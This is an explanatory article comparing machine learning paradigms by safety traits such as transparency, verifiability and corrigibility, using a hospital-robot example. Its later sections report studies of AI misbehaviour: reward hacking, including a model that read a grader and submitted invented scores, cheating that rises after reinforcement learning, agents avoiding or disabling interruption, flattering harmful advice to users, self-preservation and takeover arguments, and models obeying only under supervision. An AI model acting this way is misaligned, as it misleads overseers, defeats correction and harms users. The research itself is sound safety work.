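# Comparing machine learning paradigms by their built-in safety strengths and weaknesses

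## What a machine learning paradigm is, and which traits count as safety traits

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by learning from examples or experience, without anyone having to write out every step. A *paradigm* is a family of AI methods that share a form of model, a way of learning, or both. Well-known paradigms include decision trees, logic programs, Bayesian models, deep reinforcement learning and transformers. People who work on AI safety often rank paradigms against each other. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, has a category for work on alternatives that "might be fundamentally safer than deep learning". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Everitt and Hutter (2018) report that critics often call reinforcement learning "inherently unsafe".

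Saying that a paradigm is "fundamentally" or "inherently" safe or unsafe is a strong claim. Whether it is true depends on what a paradigm is, which safety trait the claim refers to, and how many members of the paradigm it covers.

### One task, five paradigms

A hospital delivery robot outside a room has to work out whether it may go in. Staff have kept a log of past cases, with the facts of each and what they decided.

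A decision tree learner works from a table. Each row is one past case, the columns hold yes-or-no facts (is there a "do not enter" sign, is anyone inside, is a delivery due), and the last column holds the staff's decision. The learner finds the column that best separates the "enter" rows from the "stay out" rows, splits the table there, and repeats the search within each part. The result might be three rules: stay out if the sign is up; enter if there is no sign and nobody is inside; and if there is no sign but somebody is inside, enter only if a delivery is due. These rules are the robot's entire model, and they are short enough to fit on a card.

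Inductive logic programming (ILP) produces logical rules instead. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe its input as three sets: background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, logically entail as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. For the robot it might store this:

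`may_enter(Robot, Room) :- serves(Robot, Ward), part_of(Room, Ward), not occupied(Room).`

In English, the rule is that a robot may enter a room if the robot serves that room's ward and the room is not occupied. The words with capital letters are variables, so the rule covers every room on every ward, including a wing that opens next year. ILP can also learn from very little data, often a single example. However, it usually follows the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything not stated as true counts as false. If nobody has recorded room 12 as occupied, the program treats it as empty. This default comes from a convention of logic programming rather than from the log, and it is a poor one for a robot deciding whether to enter a patient's room.

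A Bayesian model stores probabilities. Suppose 30% of the rooms on a ward have somebody in them at any moment, and a motion sensor fires for 90% of occupied rooms and 10% of empty ones. The sensor is silent. Bayes' rule gives the chance that somebody is inside anyway:

P(occupied | silent) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.045

To turn that chance into a decision, the robot must also weigh how bad each mistake would be. If walking in on a patient is 20 times as bad as waiting outside an empty room, the robot should enter only when the chance that a patient is inside is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Here the chance is just under that threshold, so the robot enters. On a busier ward, where the starting chance is 60% instead of 30%, the same silent sensor leaves a 14% chance, and the robot should wait. Learning here means estimating the percentages from the log. A fully Bayesian treatment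 keeps a spread of plausible values for each percentage and narrows the spread as cases come in.

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) needs no log of correct decisions. In *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, Krakovna and Leike define reinforcement learning as the general framework in which an agent interacts with an environment and receives some sort of reward signal. An engineer might set a reward of +1 for each delivery and −10 for each disturbed patient, then let the robot practise, preferably in simulation. "Deep" refers to the use of a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights. In one common design, the weights turn a camera image into an estimate, for each possible action, of the total reward to come. The agent then has only something like "enter: 0.4, wait: 0.7", without the Bayesian model's separate figure for whether someone is inside, so any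 danger behind the door can only appear as a lower estimate for entering. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that DQN, a 2015 agent of this type, can reach high scores but cannot anticipate whether an action leads to a particular dangerous situation.

The last example is the transformer, a neural network for sequences, usually of text, in which each layer updates every position using information from other positions. Its basic training is to predict what comes next from the text so far. None of its weights are reserved for hospital rooms. To use it for the robot, someone writes the ward rules, the state of the door and the delivery list into the prompt, and checks whether "enter" or "wait" is the more likely continuation. Changing one sentence of the prompt may change the decision without retraining.

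### The labels do not divide one space

These five paradigms can't simply be given a safety score each, because they describe different aspects of a machine learning system. Decision trees and transformers are *representations*, the forms that a finished model takes. Reinforcement learning is a way of training, and engineers can use it to train a transformer or, with more difficulty, a tree. Bayesian inference is a way of learning under uncertainty that applies to many representations, because one can hold a probability distribution over trees, logic programs or the weights of a neural network. It makes little sense to ask whether transformers are safer than reinforcement learning, since one system can use both.

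Current language models, which are what most people now mean by "AI", are the clearest case of systems that belong to both the transformer paradigm and the deep RL paradigm. Developers train a transformer to predict text, then train the same network further by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Anyone who holds that deep RL is dangerous and next-word prediction is benign has to explain which judgment still holds when a system is trained both ways.

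Researchers divide the field in several ways that do not match. Cropper and Dumančić repeat a common division of machine learning into symbolists, connectionists, Bayesians, analogisers and evolutionists, which has no separate category for reinforcement learning. Krakovna and Leike count evolutionary strategies as reinforcement learning, so some of the evolutionists' methods would fall under that heading. Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, treat "paradigm" as one of nine facets of the field. They represent it as an area with three edges (discrete, continuous and probabilistic) and separate it from the facet that covers techniques, tasks and applications. A neural network with probabilities over its weights would fall somewhere between the continuous and probabilistic edges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "the current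 paradigm" broadly enough to include both large language models and deep RL with search.

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) draw the most useful distinction so far for safety purposes, between paradigms that are *artefacts* and paradigms that are *techniques*. In ordinary usage, an artefact is a thing that someone builds, and a technique is a way of building it. They noticed that safety research tends to study an issue, such as whether operators can interrupt a system, under one paradigm, such as reinforcement learning, without asking what kind of thing a paradigm is. They used the distinction to show that safety research leans heavily towards certain paradigms. The two kinds are easy to confuse. For example, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at the Centre for the Study of Existential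 Risk in Cambridge led by two members of the same group, lists reinforcement learning, which is a technique, alongside oracles, which are artefacts that only answer questions.

The hospital could install the decision tree from the card in two artefacts. One is an oracle on a nurse's tablet, which displays "enter" or "stay out" while the nurse decides what to do. The other is the robot itself, which acts on the answer. The technique is identical in both, but a wrong answer from the oracle only means that the nurse has to take a second look, while a wrong answer in the robot puts forty kilos of machinery next to a bed. Interruption is also a serious question for the robot but barely one for the oracle, which is idle between answers. Most of what a hospital would want to know about the safety of a decision tree therefore depends on the artefact it is installed in.

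### Four traits, and how one could check them

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts two views of the field. The wider view includes any work that prevents or reduces harm from AI, including bias and misinformation, while the narrower view treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Transparency, verifiability, corrigibility and robustness to distribution shift count as safety traits on both views, because each makes it easier to foresee a harm, rule it out or stop it. None of these traits is enough to make a system safe. For example, a decision tree with no branches that always answers "enter" is perfectly transparent, but a system that follows it will walk in on people even when it shouldn't.

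**Transparency** is how far a person can follow what a model computes and why it gave an output. An experimenter can test it by giving people the model and asking them to predict its output on a new case, or to name the fact that would have reversed that output, then measuring how often they are right and how long they take. Cropper and Dumančić mention a stricter standard, ultra-strong machine learning, under which a learned rule must demonstrably improve a person's own performance once they have it. This standard is much harder to meet than writing the rule in something that looks like English, and it helps researchers avoid judging readability by appearance.

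**Verifiability** is how far someone can prove a stated property of a model for every input in a given range. For the robot, one such property is that it never outputs "enter" when the sign is up. Three yes-or-no facts give only eight possible inputs, so anyone can check the tree by eye. If the robot instead had a greyscale camera with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images would have more than 24,000 digits. Running the model on every image would be impossible, so a proof would have to cover whole regions of inputs at a time.

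Testing, unlike proof, checks only a sample of inputs, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes how hard it is to infer safe behaviour across the great variety of real situations from limited observations. The weak point of a proof is the *specification*, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Never enter when the sign is up" is precise when a column in a table records whether the sign is up, but when the input is an image, in which a trolley may half hide the sign, somebody first has to say which images count as showing one.

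**Corrigibility** is a system's acceptance of being corrected, changed or shut down by its operators. In their survey of characteristics, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether the operator can halt the system, modify it or update its goals, and whether it still cooperates when the intervention conflicts with those goals. Cooperation in such conflicts is the difficult part. A robot may stop whenever a nurse presses the button, yet still fail to cooperate if, after a hundred presses by the same nurse in the same corridor, it has learned to take another corridor to avoid being stopped.

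*Safely interruptible agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) points out that a learning agent that expects reward from the interrupted actions may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the button used to interrupt it. The paper formally defines *safe interruptibility* and proves that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, already has this property, while Sarsa, another standard method, needs only an easy modification. At least part of corrigibility can therefore be studied through proofs as well as experiments.

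**Robustness to distribution shift** is how well a model keeps working when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical programme, listed it as one of five problems, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts. For a hospital robot, the basic test compares its error rate on new cases from the hospital where it trained with its error rate in a hospital that has glass doors and different signs. The result applies only to that particular shift, because no test can cover unfamiliar data in general. A robot that copes with glass doors may still fail on a children's ward. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that a system that runs for long periods without a reset has more chances to meet such shifts.

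### Where a trait sits

Suppose the robot does walk in on a sleeping patient. The cause could lie at any of four levels.

The cause could be the representation. A tree over a fixed table cannot express "any room on a ward that this robot serves", so it gave the wrong answer for the new wing. The cause could also be the *training signal*, meaning whatever learning rewards or penalises. Perhaps the engineer rewarded the agent for deliveries but forgot to penalise it for waking people. It could be the *system*, which is one particular trained model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards. A proximity sensor that cuts the motor whenever a person is within a metre would have prevented the accident, whatever the model's output. Or it could be the *deployment*, the setting in which the hospital uses the system, including its users, permissions and oversight. If the hospital had confined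 the robot to storerooms, the same wrong answer would not have woken anyone.

To test whether a trait depends on a given level, one can change that level while holding the other three fixed. The answer may differ from trait to trait. The survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues lists interpretability under the internal characteristics of an AI system, but lists the operator's ability to intervene under the effect of the external environment on the system. If that classification is right, transparency and corrigibility depend on different levels, and a paradigm could score well on one while leaving the other entirely open. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and argues that designers can build safety into and across whole systems but never solely into a model. Many people reject that position. Separating the four levels at least makes it possible to state the disagreement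 without using "paradigm" to mean all of them.

### How strong is the claim?

The claim that paradigm P "has" trait T is still ambiguous. It can mean that T follows from the definition of P and so holds for every member, that T tends to appear when people train members of P in the usual way, or only that today's examples of P have T. People often shift between these meanings, usually from a weaker one to a stronger one.

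By definition, a feedforward neural network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, with no loops or recursion. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that such a network is therefore not *Turing-complete*, meaning it cannot carry out every possible computation. Turing-completeness brings the risk that a program never finishes, and they give the example of an AI planner stuck in an infinite loop that commands ever more resources. A single pass through a feedforward network always finishes, whatever weights training produces.

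Claims like that are solid but narrow, so it matters exactly which family they cover. "Logic programs always finish" is false, because the logic programming language Prolog is Turing-complete. The claim is true of Datalog, a restricted subset of Prolog whose designers gave up expressive power for efficiency and decidability, meaning that a machine can always settle a query in finite time. A representation can also have a guarantee that the full system lacks. One pass through a transformer finishes by definition, but a language model that writes text feeds each output back in as input, and this outer loop ends only because somebody set a stopping condition.

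Arithmetic gives an example of a tendency. Citing earlier experiments, Cropper and Dumančić report that a neural system trained to add 10-digit numbers can generalise to 20 digits, but that its accuracy drops drastically at 100. This failure under distribution shift is not a limit of neural networks as such. A recurrent network, which does have a loop, can add numbers of any length if someone sets its weights by hand, because it only needs to carry a single digit from one column to the next. The usual training doesn't find such weights. A claim about a tendency therefore needs a different kind of evidence, because one counterexample does not refute it and a better training method might remove the tendency.

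The charge that reinforcement learning is "inherently unsafe" is a claim about a tendency. Everitt and Hutter collect reasons for it, including misspecified reward functions, distributional shifts and wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. They also describe ways to remove the source of each type of problem. Their remedies may or may not work on large systems, but a fault that engineers could remove while still doing reinforcement learning is not part of its definition.

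Claims that are true only of a paradigm's present examples are the easiest to make and the first to become outdated. In 2020 Cropper and Dumančić wrote that most machine learning algorithms are single-task learners that cannot reuse what they have learned. Their example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was superhuman at Go but useless at any other game, or even at Go on a slightly different board. They were right about AlphaGo, but a single language model, which like AlphaGo is a neural network, now translates, writes software and does mathematics with one set of weights.

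## The case that safety comes from the form of the model

People who favour decision trees, rule lists and logic programs argue that safety depends mainly on the form of the finished model. Anyone can read a short list of rules before using it. In their view, if people can follow a model, they can find its mistakes, prove things about it and repair it, whatever process trained it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) gives the best-known version of this argument, aimed at courts, banks and hospitals.

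### An explanation is a second model

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret. The usual remedy is to train a second, simpler model that imitates the first and present it as an explanation. Rudin objects that if the explanation agreed with the original on every input and for the same reasons, it could replace the original. So as long as anyone still needs the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, with no indication of which one.

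An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reason for them. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score, in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model of COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS does not.

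Her alternative for the same task is a rule list that the CORELS learning algorithm produced from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rate on that data is similar to that of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, then 73% of 130-item forms contain at least one.

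The rule list may be unfair, since it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even those with no record. But a defence lawyer can quickly see that and object to it, and Rudin argues that bias is much easier to detect and debate in a model of this kind. COMPAS is an imperfect example of an opaque model, because its opacity comes from a business decision. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be readable if its owner published it. A company could keep a three-line rule list secret too.

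### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The argument would be much weaker if readable models performed far worse. Many people assume they do, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes a general trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns represent things a person would recognise, such as age or income.

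Rudin's main example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The data covered about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 features each, and the task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. FICO wanted explanations of the predictions. A team that included Rudin entered a model that needed no separate explanation, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The model cuts each feature into intervals, gives points for each interval, adds up the points within ten groups of features, turns each group's total into a probability, and combines the ten probabilities. For example, an applicant whose external risk estimate is below 63 gets 1.799 points, which gives an 81.9% risk of default based on that group alone. The entry won FICO's recognition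 award.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a fuller account of the same work, compares the model with competing models. In the table below, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so guessing scores 0.5. XGBoost sums the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

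| Model | Features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable two-layer additive model | intervals | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | intervals | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | intervals | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer neural network | intervals | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost | original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression | original | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| Two-layer neural network | original | 68.4% | 0.750 |

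Accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, so the order of the first four rows means little. Cutting the features into intervals mattered more than the choice of algorithm, raising XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and the neural network's by 4.7. In the readable model, the team let the points assigned to features such as length of credit history move in only one direction, so a longer history can never raise any applicant's predicted risk. Accuracy figures don't capture this guarantee, which comes from the form of the model, as does the guarantee that a feedforward network always finishes.

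Why should a readable model do so well? Chen and colleagues point to the features. Somebody had already turned raw credit records into meaningful columns, so the algorithm had no representation left to construct. Rudin adds a more general conjecture. A finite dataset rarely singles out one best model, and she calls the collection of models that come close to the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. Finding it can be hard. For rule lists, CORELS looks for the model that minimises

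(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, a rule is included only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found the provably best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

A large Rashomon set has a drawback, since additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes. Rudin regards this as a strength because an expert can pick the version that makes the most sense. A bank that reads its chosen model learns what the model computes, which is what a safety check needs, but it may not learn why people default.

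One credit dataset from 2018 is weak evidence for a general claim, and opaque models have improved a lot since then. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) used 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053 and ranked methods on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. In the ranking that *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports from October 2026, a tuned linear model scores 1033, tuned boosted trees 1483, and the leader, TabFM, 1883. TabFM is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance so that it can handle a new table without tuning. These gaps imply that boosted trees beat the linear model on about 93% of datasets and that TabFM beats it on more than 99%. The claim that simple models lose no accuracy is therefore false if it means that they win as often as complex ones.

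Elo, however, counts a narrow win the same as a large one. *XNNTab* (2025) reports margins on seven datasets using F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree trailed XGBoost by 1.5 to 4.2 points on five of the datasets. On the other two it trailed by about 10 and 19 points, which would rule it out for most purposes.

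Additive models are also readable, and they can predict better than linear models and single trees. An additive model fits a curve for each feature and sums the results, and some versions also include a contour map for selected pairs of features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested both kinds on six datasets. On diabetes data the AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.825 for logistic regression, 0.829 for a leading additive model and 0.831 once it included pairs. On bike-rental data the typical error was 141.9 for the linear model, 99.8 for the additive model and 49.4 with pairs, because the features there interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly says that additive models compete with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but do worse where many features interact.

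Koike also complains that the learned curves and maps are often too jagged for a practitioner to interpret, even though researchers class these models as "glass-box". His method forces each map into a single smooth hill or valley. Its error on the bike data was 66.0, better than the model without pairs but clearly worse than the jagged model, so making the form readable reduced accuracy in this case.

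In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods across 216 datasets. They left out black boxes, so their results can't settle the trade-off. For yes-or-no predictions, they found no stable ranking among the readable methods, so anyone who wants a good one has to try several. The methods that search for the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

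Rudin objects to such benchmark rankings because they hold the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models let the team find false assumptions and repair the data, which improved the predictions much more. This evidence comes from one project rather than a controlled comparison, but a benchmark with fixed datasets could not detect this kind of improvement.

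The accuracy claim holds up in a weaker form than the word "myth" suggests. On many tabular datasets, a readable model is as accurate as a black box or only a few points worse, but on some it is much worse, and people find out which by trying. This weaker claim is enough to support her policy proposal. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model comes close in accuracy.

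Rudin asks for a constraint on a model's form, which engineers can impose within several paradigms, including neural networks. She describes an image classifier with a special final layer, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with stored parts of training photos, such as a typical head or throat. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it came from. However, the layers that determine what counts as similar are still an ordinary network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests that most of applied Bayesian statistics would count as readable too.

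### Adding a safety rule to a logic program

The safety claim for logic programs goes beyond readability. In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (2021), Leech, Schoots and Skalse compare ILP with deep learning on six properties: specification, robustness to input change, control over inductive bias, verification, editing after training, and interpretability. Their paper is the most direct comparison of a symbolic paradigm with neural networks.

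Specification is where ILP looks most different. The learner receives background knowledge, B, along with its examples, and an engineer can write a safety rule straight into B. Suppose the hospital from the previous section wants its robot never to enter a room whose "do not enter" sign is up:

```
false :- may_enter(Room), sign_up(Room).
false :- sign_up(Room), sign_down(Room).
```

The first line makes it a contradiction for the robot to have permission to enter a room whose sign is up. The second states that no sign is both up and down. Suppose the log records that room 9 was once empty while its sign was up. Without the safety rule, the learner might settle on "enter if the room is empty". The rule forces the learner to reject that clause, because permission to enter room 9 would produce a contradiction. Leech and colleagues call a model M *weakly consistent* if B and M together entail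 no contradiction, and *strongly consistent* if this still holds when the positive examples are added.

The learner carries on searching and returns this program:

```
may_enter(Room) :- empty(Room), sign_down(Room).
may_enter(Room) :- delivery_due(Room), sign_down(Room).
may_enter(Room) :- linen_store(Room).
```

The third clause is a mistake. Staff always sent the robot straight into linen stores, and no linen store in the log ever had its sign up, so no recorded case contradicts the clause. The program is consistent, but only with the facts in B, and it will still send the robot past the first sign that anyone hangs on a linen store.

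Even so, this is more than deep learning usually offers. Hard constraints are impractical for networks with millions of parameters, so engineers mostly add a penalty to the training objective, which discourages bad behaviour without forbidding it. But ILP's guarantee also depends on the kind of ILP. Systems that tolerate errors in their examples may override a specification supplied as examples, probabilistic ILP can violate even weak consistency, and an incomplete search can miss a program that meets every requirement. Some requirements can't be written as clauses. Leech and colleagues doubt that anyone will fully encode human values in logic, since people are inconsistent with one another and what they value depends on context. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, captures only part of what people value.

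### Finding the bad clause and removing it

A proof covers every possible room, not just the recorded ones, so it can catch what the consistency check missed. Assume that the robot enters a room only when a clause permits it, and suppose that it may enter some room with the sign up. The first two clauses can't have permitted this, because they require the sign to be down. The third requires only a linen store, so there is no contradiction, and a linen store with its sign up is a counterexample. Leech and colleagues describe a mechanical version for specifications in Datalog, the restricted logic language from the previous section, in which one adds the negation of the specification to the program and uses a standard inference procedure to search for a contradiction. The worst case is computationally hard for both logic programs and neural networks, but they judge that checking an ILP program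 is often easy in practice.

The engineer can now delete the third clause without retraining the model and run the proof again on the remaining two, and this time it succeeds. Leech and colleagues define editing as getting a model with the desired property without running the learner again, ideally while changing as little as possible. They argue that further training of a neural network gives little control over exactly what changes.

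Deletion is especially safe here because no clause contains "not", so removing a clause can only withdraw permissions. This is not true of the rule in the previous section, which let the robot in if the room was `not occupied`. If someone deleted a clause that says when a room counts as occupied, the robot would enter more rooms than before.

The engineer could also have prevented the bad clause through the *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its examples. ILP lets people choose which conditions may appear in a clause, how long a program may be, and in what order the learner searches. A template requiring `sign_down(Room)` in every clause would have made the linen-store clause impossible to learn. Deep learning researchers choose a network's architecture, but they understand much less about why training favours one solution over another. ILP's strong bias also helps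 it learn from few examples. However, an engineer who keeps tightening the template may end up writing the solution by hand, or exclude the right answer without noticing.

### Where the comparison is less favourable

ILP's robustness to input change is mixed. Leech and colleagues call a learner robust if any two training sets within some distance of each other produce models within some distance of each other, where the distance between models reflects how often they disagree on sampled cases. This differs from robustness to distribution shift. Renaming `linen_store` to `p7` throughout, or entering an example twice, leaves an ILP program unchanged apart from the new name. But in some systems, such as Metagol, the order of the examples can decide which of several consistent programs the search finds first. Negating a single example can change the output completely. A small change often has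 little effect on a neural network, though neural networks are vulnerable to changes designed by an adversary.

Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on the example's accuracy. If a nurse corrects the log to show that the robot should have stayed out of one linen store, the bad clause should disappear at once, but if the nurse ticked the wrong box, the robot loses a good rule just as quickly.

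Interpretability is ILP's most famous strength, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect. People can read a logic program clause by clause, and each condition that a human supplied has a plain meaning, though ILP systems can also invent conditions that don't. Leech and colleagues cite a user study in which people who received a learned program could apply a concept they hadn't been able to work out themselves. More complicated programs helped them less. The study had only 16 participants, which is weak support for a claim about a whole paradigm. In principle, people can also follow the learning itself, since each step is something like dropping a condition from a clause, but there can be thousands of steps, too many to read in practice.

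Another objection is that deep learning has taken over areas where ILP once did well, such as chemistry and protein structure prediction. Leech and colleagues reply that ILP's record may understate what it could do, because far fewer people work on it. They count about 130 listed ILP researchers worldwide, against about 420 at a single deep learning laboratory and 13,000 people attending NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. CORELS gives the reply some support, since better theorems and data structures made a very hard search over rule lists practical for real data. But the small number of researchers is weak evidence that ILP could do better, because researchers also leave a field when its methods stop working.

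Leech and colleagues see a deeper limit, which more money would not obviously remove. ILP's benefits apply only where the data is already symbolic, and Leech and colleagues suspect that rules can't capture most human concepts, which seem to depend on continuous features and on similarity to known examples. The robot's program starts from facts like `sign_up(room9)`, but the robot has a camera, so in practice a neural network would have to turn the image into that fact. If the network misses a sign, the logic program will apply its rules correctly to a false record and let the robot in, and the proof will still be valid for the signs as recorded. Existing hybrids of ILP and neural networks, they find, tend to lose the safety properties that made ILP attractive, and they see more promise in using ILP to write specifications for other systems.

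## The case that safety comes from what the model is trained to do

The hospital robot still needs a neural network to read door signs, as do most of the jobs that people now give to AI. Some researchers think this reliance matters less than defenders of readable models suppose, because the danger comes mainly from the training signal. For example, an engineer could give two robots networks with identical layers, then train one network to estimate whether a patient is behind a door and reward the other for each completed delivery. On this view, only the second kind of training favours finding ways around the rules.

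Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has developed this position the furthest. His nonprofit, LawZero, aims to build AI that resembles an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and has no preference about what happens in it.

### What reward for outcomes selects for

Reinforcement learning makes a network more likely to repeat whatever came before a high reward, and the reward comes from a measurement. Suppose the hospital counts a delivery whenever a parcel's tag passes a scanner beside the door. During practice, the robot happens to hold a parcel up to the scanner and drive away still carrying it. This earns +1 in four seconds instead of the two minutes a real delivery takes, so training makes the robot do it more often. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

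Training leaves more room for surprises when the reward comes only at the end of a task. If an engineer scores every turn of a vehicle's wheels, there are few ways to do well, but if the engineer gives a single reward at the end of the trip, the vehicle can earn it by any route, including ones nobody imagined.

The worry about power has a similar basis. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A robot that holds the lift for itself makes more deliveries, whatever it is delivering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a line of theoretical work for the claim that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems tend to acquire subgoals such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. An older essay on the blog Cold Takes predicts an eventual AI takeover if developers keep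 training more powerful reinforcement learners on varied tasks, with human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for bad behaviour and train it away.

Training a predictor on fixed data creates no such incentive. The engineer takes last year's log, hides whether room 12 was occupied on 3 March, and penalises the gap between the network's estimate and the record. No output can change who was in the room that day, so only a better estimate lowers the penalty. This would not hold if the engineer scored predictions against next week's events. The forecast "ward B will be quiet on Tuesday" might lead staff to send patients elsewhere, and training would favour forecasts that make themselves true.

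### Misbehaviour before and after reinforcement learning

If this argument is right, cheating should rise when developers add reinforcement learning, at least where the reward has loopholes. Several recent experiments on language models have tested this prediction.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computing tasks that offered shortcuts, such as a stray file containing the answers. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. In one task, R1-Zero had to build a small classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the classifier file, and submitted invented scores and an empty file. Thaman calls the comparison observational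 because everything after the initial training differed, not only the use of reinforcement learning.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) instead follows individual models through training. It reports how often three of them cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, at the start, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after reinforcement learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable grading. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

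| Source | Model | Cheating without or before reinforcement learning | Cheating with or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | DeepSeek-V3 against R1-Zero | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| *Countdown-Code* | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| *Countdown-Code* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| *Countdown-Code* | Qwen3-8B | 3% | 17% |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 3% | 38% |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, the first figure was measured before fine-tuning, so part of the rise may come from the examples. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning, so its increase came during reinforcement learning.

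The increases are large, but reinforcement learning does not always cause them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two reinforcement learning runs of OpenAI's o3-mini. Deception about tool use rose in the run where the model learned to cheat on its unit tests and fell in the baseline run. When training rewards cheating, though, teaching the model rules beforehand may not prevent it. Khursheed and colleagues first trained some models to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and these models still learned to cheat on the coding tasks.

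Thaman tried to close the loopholes by blocking access to stray files and checking each step more strictly. Cheating across all the models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how many tasks they completed. However, all 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, which take more effort to complete honestly but no more effort to cheat on. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard versions cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, although these increases are too small to mean much individually.

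Loopholes are harder to close when the reward is a person's approval. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on feedback from simulated users, half of whom preferred answers that were bad for them. One user, who wanted to become a fashion model, asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and a trained AI replied "Go for it!" When the AI played a life coach, larger models exploited such users much less than small ones (a rank correlation of −0.84). Larger models tended to exploit them more when the AI played a general assistant giving advice (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72). The same reinforcement learning method therefore had opposite results, depending on the AI's role and the cues in users' messages.

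A reward without loopholes is not enough to make a model safe either. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that a reward that did not favour scheming could still amplify a tendency to obey only under supervision if earlier training had planted it. A control model without the planted traits showed little of this tendency.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

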